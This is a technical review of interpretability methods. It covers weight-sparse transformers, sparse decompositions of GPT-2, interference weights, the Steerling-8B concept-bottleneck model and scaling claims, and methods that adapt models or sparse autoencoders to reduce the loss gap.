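Researchers can avoid choosing a task by asking when an individual weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated this for weights in MLP layers. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions to predict where the weight matters. A function might check whether the current token is "import" or "from".

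To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except in the places the function had picked out. For a good function, this should recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, and keeping the weight only in the other places should recover no more than 25%. The function also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens, because otherwise one that was always true might pass. Finally, they tested the best function for each weight on ten new samples of text.

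| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training clearly helped, and the gap widened on new text, where most descriptions for dense models failed. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Different weights mattered for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, so the label "detects numbers" omitted some detail.

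Still, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of the parameters in these sparse models have explanations, because a zero weight is trivial to explain. This is true, but making a model wider and adding zeros could raise that share without improving our understanding of its active weights.

The test may also miss some readable weights, because short Python functions can check nearby tokens but can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A description that passes the test explains only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

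### Starting from a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to apply their method to existing models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix W in a trained model as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, so there is no need to train a separate model from scratch.

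This creates a new set of units between A and B. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. For example, a unit with three inputs and four outputs affects 12 entries of W but needs only seven nonzero values. The method limits the total number of nonzero values, then adjusts A and B in turn so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of text. Researchers can then look for circuits among the new units.

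On GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices in the attention and MLP layers. The small errors in each replacement added up, giving a next-token loss of 3.90 nats. Training the nonzero values further, without adding connections, lowered the loss to 3.44. A model trained with sparse weights from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens, including the further training, while the model trained from the start used 2.9 billion.

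That comparison leaves out the compute used to train GPT-2, which is reasonable if the aim is to explain an existing model. But only about 68% of the weights were zero, so the result may not hold for the much sparser models that Gao and colleagues studied. The final round of training also minimised next-token loss without requiring agreement with GPT-2, so it could have made the decomposition less faithful to GPT-2.

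The two methods found about equally good circuits on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparse-trained model barely affected its performance or even improved it, which suggests the search had missed the parts the model relied on. Yan and colleagues also replaced single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters (Qwen3.5-27B). Their circuits in these models needed fewer edges than those from the other methods they tested, but the rest of each model remained dense.

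Dense models may already be easier to trace than the work on superposition suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs, and they use the neurons directly to trace circuits. However, Gao and colleagues counted edges, and a circuit with few neurons can still have many edges.

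### Connections that don't help

If some of a dense model's confusing connections do nothing useful, removing them from an explanation should barely worsen prediction. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), researchers at Anthropic, tested this on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They rewrote the model as a much larger set of direct links between tokens, positions, features and possible next tokens. These links are called virtual weights because the model doesn't store them individually, and each is a product of weights it does store.

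In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct link from "IN" makes "utions" more likely, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the link makes a prediction worse whenever it affects one. Other parts of the model usually outweigh the link, so it does little harm.

Training doesn't remove the link from "IN" to "utions" because it can't adjust that link separately from the others. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million direct links from one token to another. They all pass through a residual stream with 256 channels, and only about 2.1 million weights determine them. Changing the weights that represent "IN" to weaken its link to "utions" would also change its links to other tokens.

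Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much removing it would raise the loss. A weight's size did not predict either one well. Some of the largest weights were helpful, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to the pieces of Chinese characters, while others were harmful or had almost no effect.

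Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Much of the structure that someone would have to read therefore contributes almost nothing to prediction. But there are about 331 million virtual weights, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million, far more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped at least slightly on average. The researchers suspect that a better way of dividing the model into features would simplify it more than a better way of choosing which virtual weights to remove.

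These savings apply only to the description of the model, because deleting a virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the model's own weights. The link from "IN" to "utions" is useless, but it is a side effect of fitting thousands of tokens and features into 256 channels, which probably lowers the loss overall. According to the forum post about the OpenAI work, weight sparsity guarantees that a model has no interference weights. To get that guarantee without a higher loss, developers have to make the model much wider, which takes more compute.

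## Steerling-8B: predicting through a layer of named concepts

Someone tracing a circuit in a sparse model still has to work out what each neuron means. In a concept bottleneck model, the developers choose the meanings before training. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classification in 2020. For example, a model that grades arthritis from X-rays might first estimate whether bone spurs and other signs are present, then calculate the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor can check the estimates and correct any that are wrong.

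*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Guide Labs, 2026) applies this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model's 33,732 named concepts range from broad topics like sports to narrow ones like gradient descent, and include some features of style. An automated pipeline built the list of concepts and labelled about 11 billion chunks of training text, averaging about 110 tokens each, with the ones they contain.

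To check whether the concepts made sense, Guide Labs showed people lists of words that were unusually common in text with a given label. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and called them incoherent or noisy in 17%.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts the hidden ones. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, filling in the tokens within each block in any order. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model learns to handle missing tokens, which makes it easier to measure how much each input token matters. The company also added concepts to some ordinary next-token models, which give more direct evidence of how much the concepts raise next-token loss.

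### How a token's score splits into concepts

The concept module sits after the transformer's last layer. In an ordinary model, that layer's output, the hidden state h, goes straight to the output head. The head has a vector W for each possible token, and the dot product of h and W is the token's score, or logit. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The concept module rewrites the hidden state as a sum before it reaches the output head:

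h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ is the contribution of the known concepts. A small network gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, and k̂ adds up the concepts' learned vectors, weighted by their activations.
- û is the same kind of sum for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels and take on whatever meaning training gives them.
- ε is the residual, h − k̂ − û, which is whatever the concepts leave out.

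In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute to each token.

As an illustration, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the vector for the token "oven" is W = (2, −1). The score for "oven" is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. The module might split it like this:

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooking" (known) | 0.9 × (1, 0) | 1.8 |
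| "Finance" (known) | 0.1 × (0, 1) | −0.1 |
| A discovered concept | 0.5 × (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| Residual | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 3.0 |

In a real example from Guide Labs, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The concepts that contribute most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". "Small Number Representations" also appears, probably because the answer is a numbered list.

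The three parts always add up to exactly h because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Deleting the concept module from the finished model would not change its predictions, and the split would be just as exact with random concept vectors in any other language model. The explanation is useful only if the concepts account for much of the score and their names are right, and both depend on training.

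The residual also complicates the claim that the concepts cause the output. Setting "Cooking" to zero while keeping the residual fixed lowers the score for "oven" by 1.8. But if the module recalculates the residual, the residual's contribution rises by the same amount and the score stays at 3.

Even a perfect split would explain only the last step of the computation, not how the 32 layers below the module arrived at an activation of 0.9 for "Cooking". Guide Labs acknowledges this and doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. It does claim that the module "sidesteps" superposition because each concept has its own vector. But 33,732 vectors in a space with 4,096 dimensions still have to overlap, although the labels give each one an intended meaning.

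### What the training rewards

The training objective adds three interpretability terms to the usual prediction loss:

L = L_LM + λ_concept L_concept + λ_rec L_rec + λ_indep L_indep

Guide Labs set all three weights to 1. L_LM is the prediction loss, calculated from h̄.

**The concept loss** teaches the module to recognise the known concepts. The labels apply to whole chunks, so the module first combines a concept's activations k_t at each token t into a probability that the concept appears somewhere in the chunk:

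P = 1 − ∏(1 − k_t)

L_concept = −Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

The sum runs over all the known concepts, and y is 1 if the chunk has that label and 0 if not. Suppose a chunk has three tokens, with activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for one concept. Then P = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78. The concept adds 0.24 to the loss if the chunk has the label and 1.53 if it doesn't.

**The reconstruction loss** trains the discovered concepts to represent whatever the correct labels miss, which keeps the residual small:

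L_rec = average of ‖û − (h − k̂_true)‖²

Here k̂_true is the known part calculated from the labels instead of from the model's own activations. In the diffusion models, the average is over the hidden tokens.

**The independence loss** discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating the known ones:

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(B − 1))

Φ and Ψ contain the known and discovered parts for a batch of B tokens, with their averages subtracted, and d is the width of the hidden state. The loss is high when the two parts tend to rise and fall together.

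During pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses update only the discovered-concept part of the module, so the concept loss is the only interpretability loss that directly changes the transformer. Training also randomly drops some of the residual so that the model relies on it less.

### What a strict bottleneck costs

Without the residual, every prediction has to go through the concepts. Guide Labs tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Throughout training, its loss was well above that of the version with a residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense where guessing would give 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The company kept the residual, which avoided much of this drop in performance but meant that predictions didn't have to go entirely through the concepts.

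*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had earlier reported more favorable results. It described a module with no residual and reported benchmark accuracy that almost matched that of ordinary models. The difference may come from Guide Labs' later compression of the discovered concepts. To save memory, it built all of their vectors from 256 shared ones, so û can vary in at most 256 directions. In a test that kept the residual, this compression reduced the concepts' share of the scores from about 90% to 80%.

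Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predict from a sum of readable parts. Each token in the vocabulary has several "sense vectors", and the model adds these up with weights that depend on the context. The sum has no residual, but nobody names the senses in advance, so people have to interpret them after training, as they do with Steerling's discovered concepts. According to Guide Labs, Backpack models are much smaller than Steerling-8B.

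### Is the cost a fixed offset?

Guide Labs says that models with the concept module improve with compute at the same rate as ordinary ones, with "a small constant gap". To test this, it trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the module. For each of these four families, it chose four compute budgets, trained several sizes of model at each, and estimated the lowest loss that budget could achieve. It then fitted a curve:

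L = aC^α

C is the training compute, and a more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Family | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

These slopes differ. For the next-token models, the 90% confidence intervals are −0.062 to −0.058 and −0.072 to −0.067, which don't overlap, and neither do the intervals for the diffusion models. Because the slopes differ, the gap between the two curves in each pair changes as compute grows.

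Guide Labs doesn't give the values of a, so we can't calculate the gap in nats from the fits alone. But we can see how the gap would change if we assume that the ordinary next-token model starts with a loss of 3.00 and the concept model with a loss of 3.15. The table compares the fitted slopes with two possible meanings of "fixed offset".

| Compute | Ordinary model | Concepts always add 0.15 nats | Concepts always add 5% | Concepts with the fitted slope |
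|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 3.15 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| 10× | 2.61 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.68 |
| 100× | 2.28 | 2.43 | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| 1,000× | 1.98 | 2.13 | 2.08 | 1.94 |

With the fitted slopes, the gap disappears after about a 130-fold increase in compute, and the concept model then does better. Over a 1,000-fold increase, its loss falls by about 7% relative to the ordinary model's, and by about 12% for the diffusion models. So the fits contradict the claim of a constant gap, but in the concept module's favour.

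That result is probably too favorable. The concept list is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest ones. Guide Labs thinks this raised the loss of the small concept models and made their curves look too steep. If so, the distortion could also hide a penalty that grows slowly with scale.

The company also fitted a more flexible curve to estimate the loss a model would approach with unlimited parameters and data. For next-token models, the estimate was 1.86 nats without the concept module and 1.19 with it. This difference is hard to explain as a real effect. Since h̄ equals h, an ordinary model can make any prediction that a concept model can, so the loss it approaches shouldn't be higher.

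Steerling-8B provides a test of the diffusion fits. The simple curve predicted a loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. The flexible curve came much closer, predicting 2.61. The slopes in the table come from the simple curve, so they are not a reliable guide to results at much larger scales.

The study is also limited by its range of compute. Its budgets for the four families run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although Guide Labs describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. Only Steerling-8B, at 7.6 × 10²², goes much further, and Guide Labs didn't train a version without concepts for comparison. The study shows no sign that the gap grows quickly, but we can't tell from it whether the gap eventually closes, stays constant or grows slowly.

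Even if the gap in loss stayed constant, the ratio between the compute the two models need to reach the same loss could change. In the example above, the concept model would need about 2.3 times as much compute as the ordinary model to reach a loss of 3.00, if its loss fell at the same percentage rate. If the gap instead stayed at 0.15 nats, the concept model's loss would be 2.13 after a 1,000-fold increase in compute, and it would have used about 3.4 times as much compute as an ordinary model needs to reach that loss.

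### Size and benchmark performance

If the list of concepts stays fixed, the module's share of the parameters falls as the rest of the model grows. In Steerling-8B it is about 4%. Each known concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers each, one to detect it and one to represent it. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts eventually. With the current design, a million known concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as all of Steerling-8B.

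Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with about 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. Steerling-8B's average was 6.2 percentage points lower, or about 11% in relative terms, which Guide Labs describes as within about 10%. It trailed the best of the six, OLMo 2 7B, by almost 16 percentage points.

Steerling-8B beat two of the models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but its lead came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It scored 44% there, compared with 13% for LLaMA2 7B and 17% for DeepSeek 7B. On the other six benchmarks, it averaged 52.9%, and they averaged 54.0% and 54.6%. Steerling-8B scored only 14% on GSM8K before a later training stage that included much more maths. These results show that the model is reasonably capable for its compute, but they don't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ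 in their data and design.

### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Guide Labs tracked four metrics as its concept models grew, and all four improved with compute. It also used the smaller diffusion models to forecast the results for Steerling-8B.

| Metric | What it measures | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | How well the activations match the chunk labels | 0.002 | 0.002 |
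| Independence loss (lower is better) | Overlap between known and discovered concepts | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of a token's score that comes from concepts | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment (1 to 5, higher is better) | How well a concept's name matches the tokens it promotes, as rated by another language model | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The forecasts are fairly close, but the metrics leave out a lot. The concept loss is so small that it is presumably an average over all 33,732 concepts, most of which are absent from any given chunk. If 10 concepts were present, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same low probability would have a loss of about 0.0027. The earlier post by Ismail and colleagues measured concept detection in a way that avoids this problem, and found that it stayed flat across model sizes.

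Concept contribution counts known and discovered concepts together, so a high score doesn't mean that the named concepts explain most of the prediction. It also adds up the absolute values of their contributions. In the "oven" example, the known concepts contribute 1.7, the discovered concept 0.5 and the residual 0.8, so concept contribution is 2.2/3.0, or 73%. But if the known concepts contributed +10, the discovered ones −10 and the residual 3, concept contribution would be 20/23, or 87%, even though the concepts cancel out and the residual supplies the whole score.

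Large contributions can also have no effect on the prediction. If a concept adds the same amount to every token's score, the softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping known concepts separate from discovered ones, while more data mainly improved concept alignment. Fits that used both model size and data explained 62% to 94% of the variation between models, compared with 49% to 75% for fits that used only total compute.

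Steerling-8B's independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs blamed the rise on a schedule that hid too many tokens and on less use of the correct labels, and said the problem had not appeared in smaller experiments. Later training with a revised penalty that also covered the residual partly reversed the rise.

Guide Labs chose the metrics and ran all these tests itself, and there doesn't seem to be a published independent evaluation. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model's release, argued that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post includes no test of this, but the concern is reasonable because the module could be removed from the finished model without changing its predictions.

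Steering experiments partly test whether the rest of the model responds to the concepts. Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the hidden states in earlier layers and checked whether the text moved toward that concept. Near the end of pretraining, this worked for many concepts, but roughly a third never activated, however strong the steering. Steering also made the writing worse. On a combined score for concept and quality, with a maximum of 2, steering scored 1.02, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.16.

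Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to these added vectors, and the steering score rose to 1.15. The concepts can therefore influence the model's output, but training the model to predict through the module was not enough to make that influence reliable.

### Concept leakage

A concept's activation can carry information beyond what its name describes. Mahinpei and colleagues studied this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept named "sports" whose value also encodes gender. Its contribution to each score would still be exact, but the concept's name would be misleading.

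Suppose "sports" has an activation of 0.90 in text about a male athlete and 0.95 in text about a female one. Both values indicate that the concept is present, and their concept losses differ by only about 0.05 nats. But the output head could use the difference in activation to choose between "he" and "she". If the two words were otherwise equally likely, this could reduce the prediction loss on that token by up to 0.69 nats.

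Steerling's chunk labels leave a lot of room for leakage. Once a concept that is present in a chunk has an activation of 0.99 at one token, it adds at most 0.01 to the loss, whatever its activations are at the other hundred or so tokens. The model could use those other activations for something else with almost no increase in the loss.

The main defence against leakage is teacher forcing, which sometimes replaces the model's activations with the correct labels before the output head makes its prediction. The labels can't carry hidden information added by the model. Guide Labs used the labels all the time at first and reduced this to half the time during pretraining. In one experiment, reducing it to zero left prediction about as good but lowered concept alignment from about 3.7 to 2.6. This suggests that the concept vectors had lost some of their intended meaning, though leakage may not be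 the only reason.

Labels aren't available when people use the model, so Guide Labs did reduce teacher forcing to zero in the later stage of training. Concept alignment didn't fall this time, perhaps because the vectors had already acquired their meanings. But alignment measures only which tokens a vector promotes, so the "sports" vector could promote words about sports while its activation still encoded gender.

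The discovered concepts and the residual should make leakage into the named concepts less likely, because they can carry other information. But more of the prediction then comes from parts without names, much as softmax linear units left some features hidden from researchers. Guide Labs tries to limit this by dropping the residual more often in the later stage of training. That pushes information back toward the concepts, which could increase leakage if the information doesn't match any of their names.

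The independence loss can't rule this out. It compares the known concepts with the discovered ones, and later with the residual, but doesn't measure what each named concept contains. It also detects only linear relationships. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x² has no linear correlation with x, even though x determines it completely.

A more direct test would replace the activations with the correct labels, keep the discovered concepts and the residual fixed, and measure how much the loss rises. A large rise would suggest that the activations carry information the labels don't. Some of that information would be legitimate, since a chunk label doesn't show which tokens express the concept. Researchers could separate the legitimate information from the rest by using labels for individual tokens, which Guide Labs already has for about 400 million tokens of its steering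 data.

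## Adjusting a model to fit its sparse autoencoder

Guide Labs built named concepts into Steerling-8B during training. Most models lack such concepts, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's activations afterwards and try to interpret the features it finds. An ordinary model isn't trained to store information in a form that an SAE can reconstruct, and the reconstruction usually loses some of that information. Researchers have tried to improve the fit by changing the model, the SAE or both.

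### The loss gap

The usual measure of the fit is the loss gap, the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces a layer's real activations.

Suppose the loss is 2.50 nats normally and 2.70 with the SAE inserted. The gap of 0.20 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 18%. If a new method halves the gap, the loss with the SAE inserted is 2.60, and the typical probability is about 10% below normal.

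The gap is harder to interpret when the method changes the model, because the loss without the SAE may change too. Here are two hypothetical results:

| Model | Loss without SAE | Loss with SAE | Gap from its own loss | Gap from the original loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 | 2.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Changed model A | 2.50 | 2.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Changed model B | 2.60 | 2.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

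Both changed models have half the original gap when we measure it from each model's own loss, but model B's gap shrank only because the model got worse at prediction.

A loss gap can also miss changes in individual predictions. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and inserting the SAE swaps the last two. If the first token comes next, the loss doesn't change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole set of probabilities, p before the change and q after it:

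KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and 0.22 nats in this example. Methods that train a model or an SAE to preserve the original predictions therefore usually minimise it, and researchers report the loss gap afterwards.

### Training the model and the autoencoders together

*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a forum post from 2025, describes a language model that learned alongside its SAEs. The model was a very small version of GPT-2, with 4 layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and it learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The experimenters placed an SAE before and after every layer and used this objective:

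L = L_LM + (1/N) Σ λᵢ (Rᵢ/‖Xᵢ‖ + Sᵢ)

N is the number of layers. For each SAE, Rᵢ is the reconstruction error, Sᵢ is a penalty on active features, ‖Xᵢ‖ is the size of the activations and λᵢ is the weight on these terms. The gradients reach the model as well as the SAEs, so training can change the model's activations to make them easier to reconstruct.

The division by ‖Xᵢ‖ is meant to stop the model from lowering the penalty just by shrinking its activations, but it seems to solve only part of this problem. If all the activations became ten times smaller, a squared reconstruction error would still fall by a factor of ten after the division, and so would a sparsity penalty that adds up the strengths of the active features.

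To test whether the model itself had become easier to describe, the experimenters trained new SAEs on the finished model and on models trained without the extra terms. They repeated the comparison with ten independently trained pairs. For a given number of active features, the loss gap was usually smaller in the regularised models. The improvement was less reliable at layer 3, where regularisation sometimes made the features worse. The regularised models also did better when the experimenters replaced the activations at every layer at once, which lets errors accumulate.

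This test rules out one simple explanation, that the model had learned a code only its original SAEs could reconstruct. When a commenter asked about this, the author replied that the original SAEs were quite good, but that only new ones could show that the model's weights had changed.

The experimenters' main graph compares SAEs with about 50 active features. That is a lot for a layer with only 64 numbers, since 64 independent directions are enough to reconstruct any activations exactly. The graph therefore doesn't show much about whether a few features can explain a layer, though the experimenters also tried other levels of sparsity.

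The regularised models reached a slightly lower next-token loss after the same number of training steps, so they didn't resemble model B in the table above. However, the Shakespeare dataset is small, so the models trained on it several times and easily overfitted it. The extra terms may have helped by reducing overfitting, which would matter less for a model trained on far more text. The experimenters also chose large values of λ to make the effect visible, and found that prediction got worse when λ was too large.

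A smaller loss gap doesn't guarantee clearer features, even with new SAEs. Suppose a model tracks which of 10 characters is speaking and which of 5 kinds of sentence they are using. An SAE could describe this with 15 features, with two active at a time. It could also use 50 features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The second description is sparser, but "Romeo asking a question" and "Romeo giving an order" are unrelated features, and no single feature stands for Romeo.

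A model trained to suit SAEs might learn to store information in this combined form. The experimenters acknowledged that each SAE feature could end up combining several of the model's features. They saw no sign of this when they worked with the features, but didn't test for it systematically. They also said that training so many SAEs alongside a model could be impractical unless the main goal was to make the model interpretable.

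### Adapting the model around a fixed autoencoder

Chen and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach in January 2025. They start with a trained model and a trained SAE, keep the SAE fixed, and adjust the model around it using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. B might have 1,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 1,000 columns, for a total of 32,000 weights. The shared dimension, 16, is the rank of the correction. A low rank reduces the resources needed for training, but it also limits the changes the correction can make to W.

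Training adjusts A and B to reduce the KL divergence between two sets of predictions for the same text, one from the original model and one from the adapted model with the SAE inserted. Chen and colleagues found that this reduced the loss gap by 30% to 55%. In the example with losses of 2.50 and 2.70, the loss with the SAE inserted would fall to between 2.59 and 2.64.

Corrections to the layers after the SAE can compensate for consistent errors. If the SAE makes a feature 10% too weak, for example, later weights can amplify it by 11%. Corrections to earlier layers can change the activations so that the SAE loses less information. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) found that adapting the whole model with LoRA worked almost as well as his own method, while adapting only the later layers worked much less well. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come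 from changing the activations that the SAE reconstructs.

Adapting the earlier layers can also undermine sparsity. In many SAEs, a feature is active whenever its input is above zero or some other threshold, so earlier layers could push more features over the threshold. With more active features, the loss gap would shrink, but the explanation would be longer. Karvonen describes this as a way for the adapters to "cheat". It can't happen with a TopK SAE, because the number of features it keeps is fixed.

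Chen and colleagues also tested the adapted model's general capability, both with the SAE inserted and without it, and reported no harm. The test without the SAE matters because the model learned its corrections with the SAE in place. For example, if later weights amplify a feature by 11% to correct for the SAE, the feature would be 11% too strong once the SAE is removed. But these tests measure task performance, and a model can keep its score while reaching its answers differently.

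### Adjusting the autoencoder instead

Karvonen changes only the SAE, not the language model. An SAE normally learns by minimizing the mean squared error (MSE) between the original activations and their reconstruction. The MSE treats errors of the same size alike, even though some barely affect the next token and others change it completely. An earlier method, end-to-end training, adds the KL divergence to the objective throughout training. This takes about four times as much compute as ordinary SAE training, because each step runs the language model with and without the SAE and then calculates gradients through the model.

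His method adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, out of 500 million in his main experiments:

L = ½(MSE + α × KL), where α = MSE/KL

The value of α is recalculated for each batch of text. If the MSE is 2.0 and the KL divergence is 0.01, then α is 200 and each term contributes 1.0 to the total. The total still equals the MSE, so a sparsity penalty chosen for ordinary training keeps the same relative weight.

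This short stage reduced the loss gap by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, it matched or beat end-to-end training in about half the time when the SAE used 40, 80 or 160 active features. With only 20 active features it did worse, apparently because 25 million tokens were not enough.

Karvonen kept the MSE in the objective because a model can reach the same prediction from many different activations. In one test, training on the KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss on new text but a much worse reconstruction. An SAE can therefore have a small loss gap even if it reconstructs the activations poorly.

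He also compared several ways of closing the gap. Adding a small linear layer or a small neural network after the SAE gave about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the SAE. But adding either one to an already fine-tuned SAE helped very little.

If part of the gap comes from one simple error, several methods can each correct it, but combining them doesn't reduce the gap further. Suppose this error accounts for 0.08 nats of a gap of 0.20, and each of three methods can correct it. Any one of them reduces the gap to 0.12, and using all three also leaves it at 0.12. Adding up their separate benefits would wrongly predict a gap of −0.04, meaning that the SAE improved the model's predictions.

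Another experiment supports this explanation. A rank-2 LoRA correction to the SAE's weights gave more than half the benefit of full fine-tuning, even though it can change a matrix's output in only two directions. Some of the error may be shrinkage, in which a sparsity penalty makes features weaker than they should be. Shrinkage can't account for all of the error, because TopK SAEs also improved and they don't need such a penalty.

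These results weaken the case for adapting a language model just to reduce the loss gap, because fine-tuning the SAE does slightly better and leaves the model unchanged. The results are less relevant to the forum experiment, in which the model learned its features under the influence of SAEs from the start.

### A smaller gap with mixed benefits

Karvonen tested whether the improved SAEs were more useful with SAEBench, a set of interpretability tests. He fine-tuned existing SAEs for 15 million tokens. Some were TopK SAEs, and others used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty. On three of the tests, the two kinds changed in opposite directions:

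| Test | What it measures | ReLU SAEs | TopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as a city's location, without altering related facts | Better | Worse |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether switching off features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue | Worse | Better |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether switching off a concept's features disrupts a probe for that concept | Worse | Better |

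The changes in TopK SAEs were generally smaller and less consistent. ReLU SAEs also improved at sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature matches a known concept.

SAEs trained end to end from the start had about the same loss gap as the fine-tuned ones but did notably worse on several tests, including all three in the table. Karvonen suggests the order of the training data may be the cause. Ordinary SAE training shuffles activations from many texts, while calculating the KL divergence requires tokens from the same text to stay together. Larger batches might reduce this problem, but the scores hardly changed when he fine-tuned SAEs with batches of 32 texts instead of 2.

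Alternatively, the end-to-end SAEs may describe the model's computation more accurately but score worse on tests that favour separate concepts. If a model mixes a city's country with its language, a faithful feature would mix them too, and this would count as a failure on RAVEL. A low score could therefore mean either that the SAE describes the model poorly or that it accurately describes a model that mixes concepts.

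A smaller gap has a more obvious benefit for circuit analysis. Researchers who trace a behaviour through SAE features have to include an "error node" for everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. This node is often among the most important parts of the circuit, but nobody can say what it represents. Better reconstruction should make it less important, although Karvonen didn't test this on circuits.

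### Which model do the features describe?

The three methods make different changes, so their smaller loss gaps support different claims.

| Method | Change to the language model | Change to the SAE | What happens to the original model's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum experiment | All weights, throughout training | Trained with the model, then replaced for the tests | There is no earlier model to compare |
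| Chen and colleagues | Small corrections | None | It stays the same |
| Karvonen | None | Fine-tuned for a short time | It falls by 20% to 50% |

Chen and colleagues' method does not improve the SAE's description of the original model. The SAE and the original weights are unchanged, so inserting the SAE into the original model still gives a loss of 2.70 in our example. The loss is 2.60 only with the corrections in place.

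That may not matter if people use the adapted model. If they also leave the SAE inserted, everything that passes through that layer has to go through the SAE's features, so there is no separate error to explain, but some of the rise in loss remains. Removing the SAE may improve the model's predictions, but the features would again only approximate the layer's activations.

Studying the adapted model can mislead researchers about the original. Suppose the original model estimates a user's age from their writing and adjusts its answers accordingly, but the SAE doesn't capture this estimate. During adaptation, the model might learn to give nearly the same answers using the user's vocabulary, which the SAE does capture. The loss gap would shrink, and a researcher would correctly conclude that vocabulary influences the adapted model's answers. If they drew the same conclusion about the original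 model, they would miss the role of its age estimate.

Researchers could check the original model by inserting the SAE into it and measuring the gap again. They could also switch off the same feature in both models and see whether the answers change in the same way. Similar average losses would not be enough, because the two models could still respond differently when the feature is switched off.

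The forum experiment doesn't allow such a direct comparison, because the regularised model never had an unregularised version. Its features describe a model that developers could train and use instead of an ordinary one. To learn about a model already in use, they would have to study that model.

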